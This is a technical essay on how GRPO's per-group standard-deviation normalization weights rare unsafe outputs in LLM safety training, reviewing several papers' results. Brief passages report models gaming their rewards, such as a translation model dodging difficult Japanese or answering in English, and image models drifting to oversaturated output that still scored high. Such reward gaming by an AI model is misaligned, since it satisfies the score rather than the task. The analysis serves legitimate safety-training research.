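*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* compares advantages calculated from a group's mean reward with those calculated from the model's true success rate. On a prompt with q = 1%, the true mean reward is 0.99, so the true mean-centred advantage is 0.01 for a refusal and −0.99 for an unsafe answer. A group of seven refusals and one unsafe answer has a mean reward of 0.875, so each refusal gets an advantage of 0.125, which is 12.5 times its true advantage. The unsafe answer gets −0.875, which is about 12% too small in magnitude.

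This is a selection effect of counting only mixed groups. At q = 1% and G = 8, leaving out the all-refusal groups lowers the average group mean from 0.99 to 0.87. Calculated from the paper's closed formulas, the average advantage over all mixed groups is 0.129 for a refusal and −0.866 for an unsafe answer.

The paper concludes that incorrect answers to easy prompts receive too small a penalty, but with mean-centring alone, this overstates the problem for rare unsafe answers. All-refusal groups contain no unsafe answers, so excluding them cannot change the average penalty for an unsafe answer. That average, −0.866, is −0.99 times the factor of 7/8 that mean-centring applies everywhere. Including all-refusal groups does lower a refusal's average advantage, from 0.129 to 0.00875, which is 7/8 of 0.01.

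Dividing by the standard deviation makes the shortfall much larger. A trainer who knew the true rate would divide by √(0.99 × 0.01), or 0.0995, which gives the unsafe answer −9.95 and each refusal +0.10. Estimates from the group give −2.65 and +0.38. The paper proves that as prompts become very hard, a correct answer's normalized advantage approaches √(G − 1) while its true value grows without bound, and the same holds for a single failure on a very easy prompt. The penalty of −2.65 is therefore three times the one under mean-centring alone, but only about a quarter of the one under GRPO's large-group objective.

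The paper tested for the effect with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on two collections of mathematics problems. It took 50 problems from each collection that the model had failed exactly once in eight attempts, then sampled 128 attempts per problem. Only 12 problems in one collection and 21 in the other had a failure rate below one in eight (fewer than 16 failures), so for most problems the group of eight had not exaggerated the failure rate. The theorem holds at a fixed success rate, whereas these problems had a wide range of success rates. In late safety training, most harmful prompts may have unsafe rates far below one in eight, in which case nearly every group with one unsafe completion would exaggerate the unsafe rate.

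The paper's remedy, HA-DW, rescales advantages according to whether a group did better or worse than the model's recent average reward. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 46.5 to 48.7. It would need changes to work for rare unsafe answers. If the recent average reward is 0.99, a group with a mean of 0.875 counts as a hard prompt, and the method's difficulty term shrinks the unsafe answer's penalty by about 11% (calculated from its formula), whereas the theorem implies that the penalty should be increased.

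Excluding unanimous groups changes training if the trainer resamples the same prompt until its group is mixed. A prompt with q = 1% then produces an update at every step instead of at 7.7% of steps, so it counts about thirteen times as much, whether or not the trainer divides by σ. Dividing by σ has a much smaller effect, a factor of 1.5. If the trainer replaces unanimous groups with groups from other prompts, the relative frequencies at which prompts produce updates stay the same.

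### One refusal among seven unsafe answers

The formulas are symmetric, so the advantages have the same sizes with opposite signs when seven of eight completions are unsafe. The single refusal gets +2.65 with division by the standard deviation and +0.875 without it, while each unsafe completion gets −0.38 with the division and −0.125 without it. The group again has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group with the division and 44% without it.

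Groups with a single refusal occur on prompts with which the model usually complies. They make up 28% of groups of eight when the unsafe rate is 95%, but practically never occur when it is 1%. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to rare refusals when a model starts safety training rarely refusing, and to rare unsafe answers once it usually refuses.

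## Does a heavier penalty for unsafe output survive the division?

Some unsafe answers are far worse than others, but giving a worse one a larger penalty doesn't change the update if it is the only unsafe answer in its group and the refusals all score the same. Suppose seven refusals score 0 and one unsafe answer scores −c, where c is the penalty. The group mean is −c/8, so the unsafe answer scores −7c/8 after mean-centring. Dividing by the standard deviation, c√7/8, cancels c and leaves an advantage of −√7, or about −2.65, whether the penalty is 1 or 10. In a group of G answers, the advantage is −√(G − 1). Without the division, the advantage in the group of eight would be −0.875 for a penalty of 1 and −8.75 for a penalty of 10.

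This matters most when a trainer wants some prompts to count more than others. Suppose one prompt asks for an insult and another for a nerve agent, and the trainer sets penalties of 1 and 10 for unsafe answers. If each group contains one unsafe answer among refusals, GRPO gives both unsafe answers an advantage of −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch would keep the ten-to-one ratio, because both groups would share a divisor.

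If a single group contains unsafe answers of different severity, the penalties do affect the advantages, though not always as intended. For example, if six refusals score 0, one answer scores −1 and one scores −10, their advantages are +0.42, +0.11 and −2.63. The mildly unsafe answer gets a positive advantage because it scores above the group mean of −1.375. Mean-centring causes this, so Dr. GRPO has the same problem.

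### What a larger penalty does to helpfulness

A larger penalty does have an effect when the safe answers receive different scores. Suppose a judge also scores helpfulness, and seven safe answers score 0.60, 0.65 and so on up to 0.90. The table shows their advantages with and without one unsafe answer added to the group.

| Group | σ | Least helpful safe answer | Most helpful safe answer | Difference | Unsafe answer |
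|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven safe answers | 0.10 | −1.50 | +1.50 | 3.0 | – |
| With one unsafe answer at −1 | 0.59 | +0.12 | +0.63 | 0.51 | −2.61 |
| With one unsafe answer at −5 | 1.90 | +0.30 | +0.46 | 0.16 | −2.64 |

Lowering the unsafe score from −1 to −5 barely changes the push against the unsafe answer, but it cuts the difference between the best and worst safe answers by more than two thirds. Without the division, that difference is 0.30 in all three groups.

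Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give a formula for this effect. When a trainer adds several weighted rewards and then normalizes the sum, each standardized reward enters the advantage with an effective weight of

λₖσₖ/σ,

where λₖ is the weight the trainer chose, σₖ the standard deviation of that reward within the group and σ that of the weighted sum. To apply it to the table, suppose that the unsafe answer has a helpfulness of 0.75 and a safety penalty of 1.75 or 5.75, which gives totals of −1 and −5. The larger penalty raises the effective weight on safety only from 0.987 to 0.999, while the effective weight on helpfulness drops from 0.16 to 0.05.

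How much this weakens helpfulness training depends on how often unsafe answers occur. At an unsafe rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight contain no unsafe answer, and helpfulness has its full effect in those groups. At a rate of 20%, 83% of groups contain at least one. The compression therefore mainly affects prompts where the model still gives both safe and unsafe answers, and a trainer might well want the model to learn which of its safe answers to those prompts are useful.

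### Nearly equal scores

The opposite problem arises when a judge gives continuous scores and all the completions are about equally good. Unlike 0-or-1 rewards, continuous scores are rarely exactly equal, even in a group of refusals, so dividing by the standard deviation scales up the small differences between them to a standard size.

The reward used by Kim and colleagues, 1 minus the highest risk score from a moderation service, has this problem. Suppose three of their four completions have a risk score of 0.001 and the fourth has 0.002. All four are harmless, yet the fourth gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it were plainly dangerous and got a reward of 0 while the others got 1. If most harmful prompts already produce only refusals, such groups make up most of the batch, and the model learns from small quirks in the moderation service's scores.

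Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, with groups of eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores varied less within each group and training with it failed earlier, which fits the explanation, although the two reward models differ in other ways.

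Their analysis describes the gradient as proportional to 1/σ, which is true only if the distances from the mean stay fixed. In practice, they shrink along with σ, so the division makes a low-σ group's advantages as large as those of a group with real differences, but no larger.

Pref-GRPO replaces each image's score with a win rate. A judge compares every pair of images in the group, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang and colleagues also converted the UnifiedReward scores into win rates without changing the judge. This considerably reduced the dark drift but raised the overall score on their image benchmark only from 63.6 to 64.3. With a judge built for pairwise comparison, the score reached 69.5, so most of the total gain came from changing the judge. Comparing pairs raised the time spent computing rewards in each training step from 3 to 7 seconds for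 groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds for groups of sixteen.

Pref-GRPO still divides the win rates by their standard deviation, so these experiments do not show whether the division is the cause. Win rates would also be a poor fit for rare unsafe answers. If a judge ranks eight answers consistently, their win rates rise from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and their advantages rise from −1.53 to +1.53 in equal steps. An unsafe answer ranked last would be one step below the worst refusal, the same gap as between any two adjacent refusals. Eight equally good refusals would get the same spread of advantages if the judge ranked them consistently on an irrelevant feature.

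### A larger constant, a floor, or no division

The small constant δ in the denominator limits the amplification only when σ is about as small as δ. Adding δ multiplies every advantage by σ/(σ + δ), which halves the advantages when σ = δ. A trainer could keep the divisor from falling below some minimum by choosing a much larger δ or setting a floor. The next table gives the advantage of one low-scoring answer among seven equal ones under each rule, for three score gaps.

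| Divisor | Gap of 0.001 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | −2.65 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| σ + 0.00001 | −2.57 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| σ + 0.1 | −0.009 | −2.03 | −2.57 |
| σ, with a floor of 0.1 | −0.009 | −2.65 | −2.65 |
| σ, with a floor of 1 | −0.0009 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| No division | −0.0009 | −0.875 | −8.75 |

With AReaL's default constant of 0.00001, the division still amplifies a reward gap of 0.001 almost fully. A floor of 0.1 removes that amplification but doesn't make the advantage reflect severity, because a group with a real unsafe answer has a σ well above the floor. With a floor of 1, a heavier penalty makes the advantage more negative until the gap reaches about 3, after which the advantage stays at −2.65. This would be a reasonable compromise for a designer who wants two or three grades of severity and a limit on any single advantage. However, the floor has to match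 the scale of the reward, so a change of judge could make it useless.

Without the division, a heavier penalty produces a larger update at every scale, but prompts with widely spread scores then dominate the batch. Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious danger in safety training for image models. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, they argue that rewards are typically larger and more variable on unsafe prompts than on benign ones, which makes ordinary updates overcorrect and damage unrelated abilities. They call normalization within the group "crucial" for preventing this. Their method lowered the share of inappropriate images from 48.9% to 18.1% and improved scores on a test of how well images match their prompts. These figures compare the whole method with the original model, so they don't show how much the division contributed.

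### Normalizing each reward separately

If safety and helpfulness are scored separately, a trainer can normalize each score within the group before adding them. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MO-GRPO*. They first prove that when GRPO normalizes a sum of uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. The reward with the largest standard deviation therefore influences the advantage most. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability, where higher is better for both.

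| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

A separate language model judged the preferences in the last column. The model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and in one example it avoided Japanese entirely and answered in simple English. Dr. GRPO did only somewhat better, because removing the divisor doesn't change the balance between rewards within a group.

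MO-GRPO's advantages don't change when a trainer multiplies one of the rewards by a positive constant. Ichihara and colleagues present this as a benefit because nobody has to tune the reward scales by hand. But it also means a designer can't make safety count ten times as much by multiplying the safety reward by ten.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends this scheme by weighting each normalized reward and then normalizing the summed advantages over the whole batch. Its motivating example is a group of two completions with two 0-or-1 rewards. GRPO gives total scores of (0, 1) and (0, 2) the same advantages, −0.71 and +0.71, although the better completion satisfies one reward in the first case and both in the second. Normalizing each reward separately doubles the advantages in the second case. The batch normalization keeps the overall scale steady as the number of rewards grows,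 and some training runs failed to converge without it.

*GDPO* tests constraints on format and length, not safety. It trains Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a format reward of 0 or 1 and a correctness reward between −3 and 3, and averages the results over five runs. GRPO produced the correct format 76.3% of the time and GDPO 80.7%. GRPO without the standard-deviation division produced it 0% of the time, below the original model's 4.7%, while its tool-calling accuracy was close to that of ordinary GRPO. A likely reason is that, without the division, advantages are much smaller in groups where only the format varies than in groups where correctness varies. The division puts them on a similar scale. A 0-or-1 safety reward added to a helpfulness score with a much wider range could have the same problem. Later papers that use GDPO include *APE* (2026), on rewriting prompts for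 image models, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), on answering questions with a search engine.

A drawback of separate normalization is that it can change which answer in a group ranks higher, which dividing a single total by σ never does. Suppose the seven safe answers from earlier, with helpfulness from 0.60 to 0.90, each get a safety reward of 1. An eighth answer is unsafe and gets a safety reward of 0 but a helpfulness of 1.0, since full compliance often looks helpful. If the trainer adds the two scores before normalizing, the unsafe answer gets −2.48 and the least helpful safe answer −0.21. If the trainer normalizes them separately with equal weights, the unsafe answer gets −0.89 and the least helpful safe answer −1.07, so training discourages that safe answer more than the unsafe one. A safety weight of 1.1 would restore the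 order here, but the necessary weight changes from group to group.

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that such weights can be unreliable. In a mathematics experiment with rewards for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens, cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Only cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect. They attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. Dividing by the standard deviation may also contribute. Once nearly all answers are short enough, a single long one among their sixteen completions gets an advantage of −3.87 on length, and a weight of 0.5 still leaves a large penalty of about −1.94.

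A conditional reward, which counts brevity only if the answer is correct, worked better. On AIME, a set of competition problems, it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent for safety would be a reward that counts helpfulness only if the answer is safe. In the example above, the unsafe answer would then get an advantage of −5.12, and no safe answer would have a negative advantage. But the unsafe answer's helpfulness score of 0 would become an outlier, reducing the difference between the best and worst safe answers from 2.4 to 1.1.

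### Weighting constraints after normalization

Girgis and colleagues also weight the normalized advantages, but they adjust the weights automatically during training. The designer defines each constraint with an indicator that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and sets a maximum violation rate. The weight on a constraint rises while the model exceeds that rate and falls once it complies. This works only if a higher weight leads to stronger enforcement, which adding the rewards before normalizing does not guarantee.

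In a small simulated grid, agents had to reach a goal without stepping on lava. When the rewards were added before normalization, a lava weight of just 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to the minimum, so larger weights could reduce them little further. A likely reason, based on the formula for effective weights, is that when all eight agents in a group reach the goal, only the lava penalty varies. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the penalty's weight, so 0.01 has the same effect as 1. When Girgis and colleagues normalized first and then applied the weight, lava visits fell gradually as the weight increased.

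In a driving simulation, increasing the weight on staying within the drivable area had too little effect when the rewards were added before normalization. Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan routes with that weight fixed at either 0.25 or 0.8. The higher weight raised compliance only from 62.5% to 64.3%, compared with a rise from 66.1% to 76.5% when the weights were applied after normalization. The other weights also changed, and all four runs complied less often than the model had before reinforcement learning (78.9%), so the fixed weights were poor choices under either method.

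Automatic weights did better. With a target of 99%, compliance reached 88.7% when the rewards were added before normalization and 92.8% when the weights were applied after it. In the first case, the weight on the drivable area rose nearly to its maximum without the model meeting the target, and progress along the route kept improving even though its weight was close to zero. The second method enforced the constraint more strictly but led to slower driving, with the progress score falling from 0.868 to 0.796. An older method that uses PPO with a value model avoided collisions in 98.6% of scenes, compared with 95.5% and 95.7% for these two, though it complied less often on the drivable area than the second method and made less progress.

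Using 0-or-1 costs also helps safety training because refusals all have a cost of 0, which leaves no tiny differences between them for the division to amplify. However, a 0-or-1 cost does not reflect severity. A designer who wants to penalize instructions for a nerve agent more than an insult needs a separate cost for each, with its own weight or permitted rate, and a judge that can tell them apart.

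## Is extra weight on rare unsafe completions wanted in safety training?

A 1% failure rate matters more on a harmful request than on a mathematics problem, because someone who wants the harmful answer can send the request again. If each attempt independently produces an unsafe output with probability q, the chance that N attempts produce none is (1 − q)^N. Over 100 attempts, lowering q from 2% to 1% raises that chance from 13% to 37%, while lowering q from 50% to 49% leaves it near zero. A trainer who reasons this way wants extra weight on prompts that already rarely produce unsafe outputs, and dividing by the standard deviation provides it.

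One argument against extra weight is based on the number of unsafe outputs. If 100 people each send a request once, and q is the probability of an unsafe completion, the expected number of unsafe outputs is 100q. That number falls by one whether q drops from 2% to 1% or from 50% to 49%, so by this measure every percentage point counts equally and Dr. GRPO's flat weight is right. Training effort is also limited, and extra weight on nearly safe prompts takes some of it away from prompts that often fail. Finally, a larger share of the "unsafe" labels on nearly safe prompts may be judge errors.

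### Does a second unsafe output add harm?

Both calculations are correct, so the dispute is over the objective. Instructions for making a nerve agent cause most of their harm the first time an attacker gets them, and repeating them adds little. An attacker who keeps trying a prompt with q = 50% will almost certainly get them. Abusive messages are different because each one can hurt another person, so the harm grows with the number sent.

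Suppose the same training effort could lower q from 2% to 1% on one prompt or from 50% to 45% on another. Someone worried about 100 repeated attempts would choose the first prompt, because the second would still almost certainly produce at least one unsafe output. If the aim is to reduce the total number of unsafe outputs, the second is the better choice, with five fewer per 100 requests. The gain in GRPO's large-group objective is also slightly larger for the second prompt, at 0.100 against 0.083. In groups of eight, the difference is greater, at about 0.093 against 0.026. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore shifts weight towards nearly safe prompts, but far less than someone worried about repeated attempts would want.

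The table shows how much a given small improvement counts on a prompt with q = 1% relative to one with q = 50%. All the values are calculated.

| What training maximizes | Relative weight at q = 1% |
|---|---|
| Probability of no unsafe output on any prompt | 0.5 |
| Average safe rate (Dr. GRPO) | 1 |
| GRPO's objective, groups of eight | 1.4 |
| GRPO's objective, large groups | 5 |
| Share of prompts that withstand 4 attempts | 7.8 |
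| Share of prompts that withstand 10 attempts | 470 |

By this measure, GRPO with large groups suits defense against an attacker who tries each prompt three or four times, while GRPO with groups of eight suits defense against one who tries each prompt fewer than two times.

The top row shows that the repeated-attempts argument depends on counting each prompt separately. A trainer might instead consider it a failure if any prompt ever produces an unsafe output. The probability of avoiding that is the product of the prompts' survival probabilities, so the weight on each prompt is proportional to 1/(1 − q). A prompt with q = 50% gets about twice the weight of one with q = 1%.

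Attackers can also reword their requests. If one wording works half the time, an attacker who finds it has no reason to use another that works 1% of the time, so lowering the 1% to 0.5% does not stop that attacker. The repeated-attempts argument is strongest when no wording works often, which is more plausible late in safety training than at the start.

The arcsine weight is also symmetric, so it gives extra weight to prompts that the model almost never refuses. Neither repeated attempts nor expected harm justifies that extra weight. A trainer who wants to concentrate on rare unsafe completions would do better with a weight that rises only as unsafe completions become rare.

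### The division as a step size

Even a trainer who cares only about the average safe rate might want to divide by the standard deviation if doing so speeds up training. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* argues that it does, treating the division as a way to adapt the step size to each prompt. A gradient is accurate only near the current weights, and curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The usual rule is therefore to take long steps where curvature is low and short steps where it is high.

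The paper proves that the curvature of the success rate p on one prompt is at most 4X²p(1 − p), where X bounds the size of the features that represent the possible answers. A prompt that the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails therefore has low curvature, so a longer step is safe. Dividing by the variance p(1 − p), as this bound alone would suggest, could carry the model to a point where the curvature is higher. Over the length of GRPO's own step, the paper bounds the curvature by 2.5X²√(p(1 − p)), which is proportional to the standard deviation.

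The main theorem compares upper limits on gradient size during training. The limit is lower with the division than without it if the standard deviation, averaged over prompts and steps, is below about 0.4. A set of harmful prompts that the model nearly always refuses easily meets this condition, since the standard deviation at q = 1% is 0.1. But a comparison of upper limits doesn't prove that one method is faster. Small gradients are also a poor sign of success here, because a prompt with q = 1% already has a small gradient even though the model still fails on it under repeated attempts.

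The proof also needs several assumptions, which fit safety training to different degrees:

- Each prompt has exactly one correct answer. Many different refusals are acceptable, but this matters little, since the same argument gives a similar curvature bound for any 0-or-1 reward.
- The trainer knows each prompt's true success rate. In practice GRPO estimates it from the group, and a group of eight can give a standard deviation of 0 or at least 0.331, never the true 0.1. The step on a mixed group is then less than a third as long as the theory recommends.
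- Training on one prompt does not affect the others. A relaxed version of the theorem allows some interaction, but only if the gradients of different prompts never oppose each other.

Safety training conflicts most with the last assumption, because a harmful prompt and a similar-looking harmless one can produce opposing gradients. The evidence for the assumption comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. Across 1,000 pairs, the model's internal representations of the two problems had an average similarity of 0.088 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike arithmetic problems, which have little reason to share an answer, harmful prompts all call for a refusal.

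A measurement on the same problems weakly supports the link between curvature and variance. Prompts with higher reward variance tended to have higher estimated curvature at the same point in training, with a correlation of 0.34. The correlation disappeared when the two values came from different points in training.

The paper then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, for 500 steps with groups of eight. It repeated each run with three random seeds, and all the methods used the learning rate that worked best without division. The table shows the final accuracy.

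| Divisor | GSM8K, easier problems | GSM8K, harder problems | MATH, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2% | 87.1% | 58.3% |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1% | 85.3% | 55.7% |
| None | 95.1% | 84.2% | 54.1% |

The methods were indistinguishable for the first 100 steps. A gap opened over the next 200 steps and then stopped growing. The easier problems are the closest match to late safety training, and on those, dividing by the standard deviation reduced the failure rate from 4.9% to 2.8%. This result favours the division, but it is an average over problems and doesn't show whether the gain came from problems the model almost always solved.

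The result was not consistent in a 7-billion-parameter model. In a single-seed run, dividing by the standard deviation scored about six points higher than not dividing on held-out competition problems. In another run, averaged over three seeds, accuracy on the training problems was 85.9% with division and 86.1% without it. That model had solved 68% of the problems before training began, so a minority of prompts produced updates. According to the paper, AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, also largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient, leaving only the modest differences in weight between prompts. Safety training that starts from a model that already refuses most harmful prompts is more like training the 7-billion-parameter model than training the smaller one.

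The 2025 conference abstract of *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* reports better stability and convergence on synthetic tasks as well as GSM8K, "especially on harder problems with high reward variance". Prompts for which nearly all completions are refusals have low reward variance, so this is evidence for a benefit in a different setting.

### Weighting low rewards on purpose

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) drop the division by the standard deviation to avoid the difficulty bias, then put extra weight on low-reward completions in another way. They add this weight because later fine-tuning, even on harmless material such as mathematics, often weakens a model's refusals. Their method, Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO), is meant to produce a model that stays safe after such training.

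FRPO considers every model that later training could plausibly produce and maximizes the reward of the worst one. "Plausibly" means that the new model's average KL divergence from the current one is at most some limit ρ. The problem has an explicit solution. The worst model starts from the current probabilities, multiplies the probability of each completion by e^(−r/λ), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. Low-reward completions gain probability and high-reward ones lose it. Substituting this worst case leaves an objective that needs only samples from the current model:

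−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)],

averaged over prompts, minus the usual KL penalty. E denotes the average over completions. Economists and statisticians call this quantity an entropic risk.

The parameter λ determines how strongly low rewards count, and a smaller λ corresponds to a larger limit ρ. As λ grows, the objective approaches the ordinary average reward. For large but finite λ, it is approximately

E[r] − Var(r)/(2λ),

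so FRPO gives up some average reward to make rewards more consistent.

Rare failures matter to this objective, as an example with a 0-or-1 reward shows. At λ = 0.2, a refusal's probability is multiplied by e^(−5), or about 0.0067, relative to an unsafe answer's. If the current model is unsafe 1% of the time on a prompt, the worst-case model is unsafe 60% of the time. Lowering the current rate to 0.1% first would reduce the worst case to 13%, while lowering it from 50% to 49% would barely change the worst case, which stays at 99%. Later training can easily amplify an unsafe answer that the model gives only occasionally, which is a separate reason for extra weight that applies even without an attacker who tries repeatedly.

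For 0-or-1 rewards, the slope of the entropic-risk objective with respect to the safe rate is

λ(1 − e^(−1/λ)) / (q + (1 − q)e^(−1/λ)).

The table compares this weight at λ = 0.2 with the other two, in the large-group limit.

| Unsafe rate q | Dr. GRPO | GRPO (arcsine) | Entropic risk, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.39 |
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 31.6 | 25.7 |

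From q = 50% to q = 1%, the arcsine weight rises about 5 times and the entropic-risk weight about 30 times. The entropic-risk weight also rises only towards the safe end, which suits the repeated-attempts argument better. It levels off at 29.5 once q is well below e^(−1/λ), or 0.67% at this setting, whereas the arcsine weight keeps growing. A larger λ weakens the effect. At λ = 0.5, the entropic-risk weight rises about fourfold over the same range, slightly less than the arcsine weight.

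### FRPO in groups of eight

Sabbaghi and colleagues used groups of eight completions, which give far smaller contrasts than large groups. Estimating the logarithm of an average from eight samples also introduces a bias. They reduced it with a jackknife correction, which combines the estimate from the whole group with the eight estimates that each leave out one completion.

With this correction and a 0-or-1 reward, FRPO's formulas give an unsafe answer among seven refusals an effective advantage of −2.60 and each refusal +0.37. GRPO with division by the standard deviation gives almost the same numbers. The two methods differ in evenly split groups, where FRPO's advantages are ±0.20 and GRPO's are ±1. A group with one unsafe answer therefore counts 3.3 times as much as an evenly split group under FRPO, compared with 0.66 times under GRPO and 0.44 times under Dr. GRPO. Averaged over all groups,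 an improvement at q = 1% counts about six times as much as one at q = 50% under FRPO, compared with 1.4 times under GRPO. These figures are for the first update on a batch. Like GRPO, FRPO gets no update from a unanimous group, so it can't learn from a failure it hasn't sampled.

The actual rewards were continuous. The training set contained 1,000 harmful prompts, most of them jailbreak attempts, and 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests. For a harmful prompt, the reward was 1 minus the average of two harmfulness scores, one from OpenAI's moderation service and one from StrongREJECT, a judge for jailbreak answers. For a harmless prompt, a separate model scored helpfulness. Sabbaghi and colleagues scaled both rewards to lie between 0 and 1 because, without division by the standard deviation, one could easily outweigh the other.

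They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral-v0.1-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and adjusted the KL penalty so that every run ended about equally far from its starting point. They say the Qwen models needed more steps because they "begin with higher rewards and a smaller standard deviation, leading to smaller gradient signals". Qwen got three passes over the data, compared with two for Mistral, and a learning rate three times as high. Dropping the division therefore means that a model that is already fairly safe needs more training. Dividing by the standard deviation would have enlarged those small signals, but with continuous scores it would also have enlarged meaningless differences between equally good refusals.

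The main experiments use λ = 0.2, chosen after trying values from 0.05 to 5. The paper's approximation puts the best λ at the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2ρ). With a standard deviation of about 0.07 and KL divergences between 0.02 and 0.3 per token, it predicts a value between 0.09 and 0.35. The chosen value falls in that range, but this supports the theory less than it seems to, because ρ in the derivation limits the divergence over a whole completion, which is many times the divergence per token. The formula still implies that λ should grow in proportion to the standard deviation of the rewards. With λ set this way, FRPO in effect divides advantages by a standard deviation, but it uses one number for the whole run, so it doesn't favour any prompt.

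### What happened after later fine-tuning

Sabbaghi and colleagues found no difference in safety between the FRPO and GRPO models immediately after safety training, apart from negligibly higher safety rewards for GRPO. Any benefit on the last few failures was too small to appear in these tests, although a drop in the failure rate from 2% to 1% would barely change the average refusal rate. FRPO did score higher on harmless prompts. Sabbaghi and colleagues explain that refusing a harmless request earns almost no reward, so the rare refusal gets a strong penalty when the rest of the group answers helpfully. Extra weight on low rewards can therefore also reduce over-refusal if the training set includes harmless prompts.

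The differences in safety appeared after the models were fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. This lowered the safety reward of all the models. GRPO had the highest reward while a model was still close to its starting point, as expected of a method that maximizes the average, but it fell behind as the model moved further away. The reward held up best with λ = 0.2 for Qwen and with λ = 0.2 and 0.5 for Mistral. Lower values gave worse results, so more weight on low rewards was not always better.

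After training on Alpaca, the FRPO models refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test, than any comparison model, including Llama-3-RR, which was trained to answer harmful requests with incoherent text. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, FRPO again kept more of its safety than GRPO, with a larger gap for Mistral than for Qwen, but Llama-3-RR did better than both.

A model could keep its refusals by learning less from the later training. Sabbaghi and colleagues checked for this in Mistral. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 48.4% to 55.5% after GRPO and from 48.7% to 56.2% after FRPO. Scores for general knowledge, following instructions and coding were also close. They also tested Mistral in 48 combinations of dataset, learning rate and training method, and FRPO kept the higher safety reward across that range.

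When the later training used reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the models learned to write longer answers, which made their harmful answers more detailed too. A smaller λ preserved more safety, but GRPO and large values of λ gave slightly more helpful models. No setting from λ = 0.2 upwards was better on both safety and helpfulness.

Some of FRPO's effect depends on details other than the choice of objective. Without the jackknife correction, the safety training looked the same, but the model produced more harmful answers after later fine-tuning. Without another term, which reduces noise in the updates, the model's output became gibberish. Adding safety examples equal to 5% of the original safety set to the later training data also preserved refusals, and worked best when combined with FRPO.

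FRPO's largest reported gain over GRPO is in mathematics. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems with each method and then fine-tuned it to write code. The fine-tuning lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 such problems, from 73.0% to 42.3% for the GRPO model and to 64.5% for the FRPO model with λ = 2. The two models were equally good at coding. The best λ was ten times that for safety training because the rewards were about ten times as spread out.

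A correct answer earned a reward of 0.8 in that run, so at λ = 2 a small improvement counted only about 1.2 times as much on a problem with a 1% failure rate as on one with a 50% failure rate. GRPO's ordinary division by the standard deviation gives a larger ratio, 1.4, in groups of eight. With λ = 0.2, which puts much more of the weight on problems with rare failures, accuracy after the code training was 59.3%.

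Sabbaghi and colleagues compared a flat weight with the entropic-risk weight. Their result supports deliberately giving extra weight to low-reward completions when a trainer expects others to fine-tune the model. The experiments can't show whether the symmetric weight that comes from dividing by each group's standard deviation also protects a model against later fine-tuning, because the GRPO runs left out that division as well.

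## What happens when the unsafe label is wrong?

Extra weight on a group with one completion labeled unsafe helps only if the label is correct. When unsafe completions are rare, most of the completions a judge labels unsafe may be safe, even if the judge is accurate.

Suppose a judge flags 90% of unsafe completions and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If the unsafe rate q is 10%, then out of 1,000 completions the judge flags 90 of the 100 unsafe ones and 18 of the 900 safe ones, so 83% of its flags are right. If q is 1%, it flags 9 of the 10 unsafe completions and about 20 of the 990 safe ones, so only 31% of its flags are right. As a rule of thumb, most flags are right only if the share of safe completions wrongly flagged is below q.

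A lone flag is less likely to be correct than one of several in the same group, because several flags suggest that the model often produces unsafe completions on that prompt. Suppose 90% of harmful prompts have an unsafe rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 50%. With the same judge and groups of eight, a lone flag is correct 33% of the time, while a flag in a group with four flags is correct 98% of the time. These figures assume the judge's errors are independent.

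### Error rates of real judges

Published error rates are worse than in this example. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four open safety judges on 50 safe and 50 unsafe responses with human labels. The last two columns below apply Bayes' rule to the paper's results.

| Judge | Unsafe responses missed | Safe responses flagged | Flag right at q = 10% | Flag right at q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
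| Example above | 10% | 2% | 83% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 48% | 8% |
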